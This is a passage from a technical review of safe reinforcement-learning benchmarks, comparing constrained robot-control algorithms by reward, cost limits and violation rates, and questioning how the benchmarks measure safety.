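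The velocity tasks are also more predictable than the navigation tasks, which have random layouts, and Ji and colleagues link this to steadier training. In their table, the safe algorithms met the limit on the velocity tasks with a few exceptions, although they write that all of them did. The largest exception was TRPO-Lagrangian on the humanoid, at 2.4 times the limit.

### Tasks with little conflict

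In some tasks, a robot can earn most of the reward safely. In the circle task, for example, it can run back and forth along the parts of the circle inside the boundaries. With the Point robot, PPO-Lagrangian earned 86% of PPO's reward at 0.93 times the cost limit, while PPO's cost was 8.1 times the limit.

On level 1 of the push task, constrained agents sometimes earned more reward than PPO, which is unconstrained. The largest gap was with the Point robot, where a Lagrangian method called RCPO earned 5.3 times PPO's reward with a cost of 0.94 times the limit. A constraint can't raise the best reward available, because an unconstrained agent could always choose the same safe behaviour. PPO must therefore have learned the task badly, and the 5.3 figure mostly reflects that. The result still shows that an agent can push the box while avoiding the hazards on level 1.

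The same problem affects every score relative to PPO. In the 2019 tests with Point, TRPO-Lagrangian earned 57% of PPO's return but only 39% of unconstrained TRPO's, because unconstrained TRPO earned 1.44 times as much as PPO.

### With a limit of zero

A limit of 25 allows some violations in every episode. Wagner and colleagues instead set the limit to zero and compared 11 methods, including their own SB-TRPO, which requires each update to achieve only part of the possible cost reduction. They used two velocity tasks and the level 2 versions of five navigation tasks, and trained each method five times for 20 million steps.

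They report the share of episodes with no violation, as well as average reward and cost. These are some of the results for Point on the goal task.

| Method | Episodes without a violation | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 15% | 7.2 | 110 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47% | 2.8 | 42 |
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 2.4 | 18 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 79% | 0.11 | 17 |
| PID Lagrangian | 81% | −2.3 | 17 |
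| CPO | 86% | −1.5 | 9.3 |
| C-TRPO | 88% | −2.5 | 8.7 |

CUP takes a step for reward and then projects the policy back towards the limit, and C-TRPO is CPO with a reshaped trust region. Agents further down the table are safer, but their reward falls below zero. Reward can be negative because the simulator adds reward for each movement towards the goal and subtracts it for each movement away.

A robot that never moved would earn zero reward, and on this task it should have no violations, since it starts clear of obstacles and nothing on the floor moves by itself. It would beat CPO, C-TRPO and the PID method on both safety and reward. Their high safety figures are therefore poor evidence that they learned to navigate safely. In videos of the similar task with the Car robot, Wagner and colleagues saw CPO and C-TRPO avoid the part of the floor where the goals and hazards are.

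SB-TRPO is the most useful of these agents because it makes progress on the task and avoids violations in most episodes. But nearly a third of its episodes still contain a violation, and those episodes have about 56 unsafe steps on average, since the average cost over all episodes is 18. Its reward of 2.4 is also less than a tenth of what TRPO earned in OmniSafe's tests when it ignored cost.

Results were much better on the easier tasks. SB-TRPO avoided violations in 99% of episodes on the circle task with Car and in every episode on the velocity task with Hopper, a one-legged robot. CPO did just as well with Hopper. On the circle task, CPO was also safe in 99% of episodes but earned only about an eighth of SB-TRPO's reward, because the robot shuffled back and forth near the centre instead of circling.

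Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations partly to sparse cost signals, since a near miss and staying far from a hazard both receive a cost of zero. They recommend combining SB-TRPO with further safeguards once the robot is in use.

### What happens when the limit rises to 15

Wagner and colleagues also trained four of the other methods with a limit of 15. They combine reward and safety in one figure, "safe reward", which counts the reward of any episode with a violation as zero. CPO's results changed as follows.

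| Task | Limit 0: safe episodes | Limit 0: safe reward | Limit 15: safe episodes | Limit 15: safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, circle | 99% | 0.96 | 54% | 8.3 |
| Point, push | 77% | −1.2 | 61% | 0.24 |
| Point, goal | 86% | −1.3 | 69% | 0.29 |
| Swimmer, velocity | 99% | −3.8 | 0.1% | 0.001 |

On the harder push and goal tasks, CPO gained a little reward but became clearly less safe. Wagner and colleagues' conclusion that agents gain little from the higher limit on easier tasks is only partly right. On the circle task, CPO's safe reward rose more than eightfold, even though almost half of its episodes counted as zero, and C-TRPO's rose from 0.54 to 11. TRPO-Lagrangian's results fit the conclusion better, since its safe episodes fell from 81% to 44% and its safe reward fell from 11 to 6.8.

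The swimmer's result comes largely from how safe reward is measured. With a limit of 15, nearly every episode had at least one step over the speed limit, so the safe reward would be close to zero however well the robot swam.

A stronger argument against using one limit everywhere is that tasks differ in how much cost an agent must incur to make progress. Wagner and colleagues estimate this cost at about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks, about 10 for pushing the box with Point, and well below 1 on the circle and velocity tasks. A limit of 25 is therefore far looser on some tasks than on others, and an agent can meet it on an easy task while being much less safe than it could be.

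### Better learners lose less reward

*SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, November 2026) reports new results on Safety-Gymnasium. The experiments used off-policy algorithms, which store past experience and learn from it repeatedly, while PPO, TRPO and CPO discard their data after each round of updates. The paper's own method guides the policy during training instead of correcting the robot's actions as a safety layer would. When the learned cost estimate for an action is over the limit, the method tries small random changes to the action and pulls the policy towards the best of them.

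The next table combines their results with OmniSafe's for the level 1 tasks with Point. Each cell gives reward, then cost. The cost limit is 25 for every method except plain TRPO. TD3 is a standard off-policy algorithm.

| Method | Source | Training steps | Goal | Button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, ignoring cost | OmniSafe | 10 million | 27.2 / 46 | 30.6 / 134 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | OmniSafe | 10 million | 18.5 / 23 | 6.9 / 31 |
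| CPO | Liu and colleagues | 3 million | 7.1 / 19 | 12.0 / 31 |
| TD3-Lagrangian | Liu and colleagues | 3 million | 23.5 / 24 | 34.7 / 17 |
| TD3 with SGPC | Liu and colleagues | 3 million | 23.3 / 10 | 33.8 / 9 |

On the button task, TRPO-Lagrangian earned less than a quarter of the reward that TRPO earned when it ignored cost, but most of that loss probably wasn't necessary for safety. TD3-Lagrangian, which uses the same kind of adjustable penalty, met the limit and earned more than the TRPO agent that ignored cost, with less than a third of the training. These results come from two separate sets of experiments, and a TD3 agent that ignored cost might earn even more. Latyshev and colleagues' planning agent also supports the conclusion, since it earned only about 2% less reward on the goal task than a similar planner that ignored cost.

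Liu and colleagues also tightened the limit from 25 to 5. On the goal task, TD3-Lagrangian's reward fell only from 23.5 to 22.7. But the reward of a PID Lagrangian method built on SAC, another off-policy algorithm, fell from 26.2 to 11.4, and its results varied so much that some runs had probably failed to learn the task.

A cost limit of zero now looks achievable on the velocity tasks. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) reports high rewards in 11 environments with average costs of 0.03 or less. The other methods tested were less consistent. The ant trained with PCPO, a projection-based version of CPO, walked backwards.

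There is less evidence of such progress on level 2 navigation. Liu and colleagues tested only level 1 of the goal and button tasks, and Latyshev and colleagues' agent kept only half the reward on the goal task with more obstacles.

### When a penalty costs reward

TRPO ignores cost, which is equivalent to setting the penalty weight to zero, and on the level 2 goal task with Point it spends about a fifth of its steps doing something unsafe. With a small weight, the agent avoids only the unsafe shortcuts whose penalty exceeds the reward they gain, and it keeps taking the more rewarding ones.

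A weight that is too large has the opposite effect. The agent incurs the penalty long before it learns to reach a goal, and moving less is the quickest way to reduce it. Hazra and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to reach a rock on the far side of a pond. If the reward for staying safe is too large, the robot keeps well away from the water and never reaches the rock.

The right weight also differs between tasks. Zhang and colleagues' penalty method, P3O, penalizes cost above the limit, using a factor that the engineer sets in advance. In OmniSafe's tests, it got 85% as much reward as TRPO-Lagrangian on the velocity task with a two-legged walker, and met the cost limit. On the level 1 goal task with Point, its reward was 1.6, compared with 18.5 for TRPO-Lagrangian, and its cost of 31 was over the limit. Better tuning might have helped, but an adjustable weight avoids the need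 to find the right factor for each task.

Removing the last few violations tends to reduce task reward the most. *RECREG*, published in October 2026, compares safe versions of DreamerV3 on the level 1 goal task with the Point robot.

| Version of DreamerV3 | Return | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 22.2 | 5.6% |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 19.1 | 1.1% |
| *RECREG*'s shield | 17.3 | 0.50% |
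| Goodall and Belardinelli's shield | 16.7 | 0.38% |

The Lagrangian version removed 80% of the violations but lost 14% of the return. Goodall and Belardinelli's shield removed a further 13% of the original violations and lost another 11% of the return, more than four times as much return per violation removed. The exact ratio isn't reliable because the methods differ and results vary somewhat between runs.

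Wagner and colleagues found a similar trade-off within a single method. In a version of SB-TRPO with learned value estimates, they required each update to achieve 80% of the possible cost reduction instead of 75%. On the level 2 goal task with Point, the share of safe episodes rose from 51% to 69%, but safe reward fell from 5.0 to 1.7.

### Average cost hides bad episodes

Both benchmarks evaluate an agent mainly by its average cost. Liu and colleagues report a mean cost of 12.6 and a standard deviation of 16.7 for the SAC version of their method on the goal task. The mean is about half the limit, but an episode one standard deviation above it would exceed the limit.

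*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) counts such episodes directly, on a driving task from a separate benchmark, Bullet Safety-Gym. PPO-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 36.1. Only 21% of its episodes exceeded the limit, but most of those (13% of all episodes) had a cost of more than four times the limit, which the mean does not show.

A low cost can also come from the way the test works. OmniSafe includes a version of TRPO that ends an episode early when the agent reaches its cost limit. On the level 2 goal task with Point, it earned a reward of 8.6, the highest of any constrained method in those tests. Its cost was exactly 25.00 with no variation, both on this task and on four other navigation tasks. Apparently every test episode reached the limit and then stopped. The simulator can end an episode at any moment, but a real robot would need a safe way to stop.

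### Results that are hard to compare

Researchers often change the test along with the algorithm. Huang and colleagues, for example, gave SafeDreamer both front and rear cameras, and changed its sensor readings in other tests. Training lasted 1 million steps in some of Liu and colleagues' tests, 20 million in Wagner and colleagues', and 100 million for Doggo in 2019.

The length of training doesn't explain every difference. On the level 1 button task with Point, CPO earned a reward of 4.0 after 10 million steps in OmniSafe's tests and 12.0 after 3 million steps in tests by Liu and colleagues. On the goal task, it earned more with the longer training, 20.5 instead of 7.1. Such gaps between two runs of the same algorithm are larger than many of the improvements that papers report.

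Tuning may favour the new method in a comparison. Ray and colleagues tuned their algorithms by hand and warn that the results aren't the best each could achieve. Wagner and colleagues chose SB-TRPO's main setting after a light search on these tasks, but ran the other methods with the default settings of SafePO, a library whose published results use a limit of 25. Some of those methods might have done better with a limit of zero if their settings had been chosen for that limit.

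Methods can also have different targets. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) trains its agent to be safe at every step and reports a cost close to zero, while some competing methods train theirs to keep average cost within a budget. An agent with a budget has no reason to go far below it, so its higher cost doesn't prove that it would be worse at avoiding violations if it were trained to avoid them at every step.

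Later work has also focused less on harm during training, which was Safety Gym's original concern. Ji and colleagues report reward and cost in their main results, but not cost rate, and Wagner and colleagues assume that training takes place somewhere harmless. Ray and colleagues had expected agents with a memory or a world model to do best on cost rate, because an agent that discards its experience has to keep having accidents to learn from them.

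### The hazards are known in advance

In both benchmarks, the designers decide what counts as unsafe, and the simulator reports every violation correctly. The layout is new in each episode, but the kinds of hazard are the same as in training. Good results therefore show that an agent can respect a correct cost function, but not how it would behave if the cost function left out a danger or the robot met an object it had never seen.

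Ray and colleagues suggest further experiments, such as training an agent under one set of safety requirements and moving it to another, or learning the cost from people's judgements. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks don't fully cover the safety of people working alongside robots, and that results in simulation may not carry over to physical machines.
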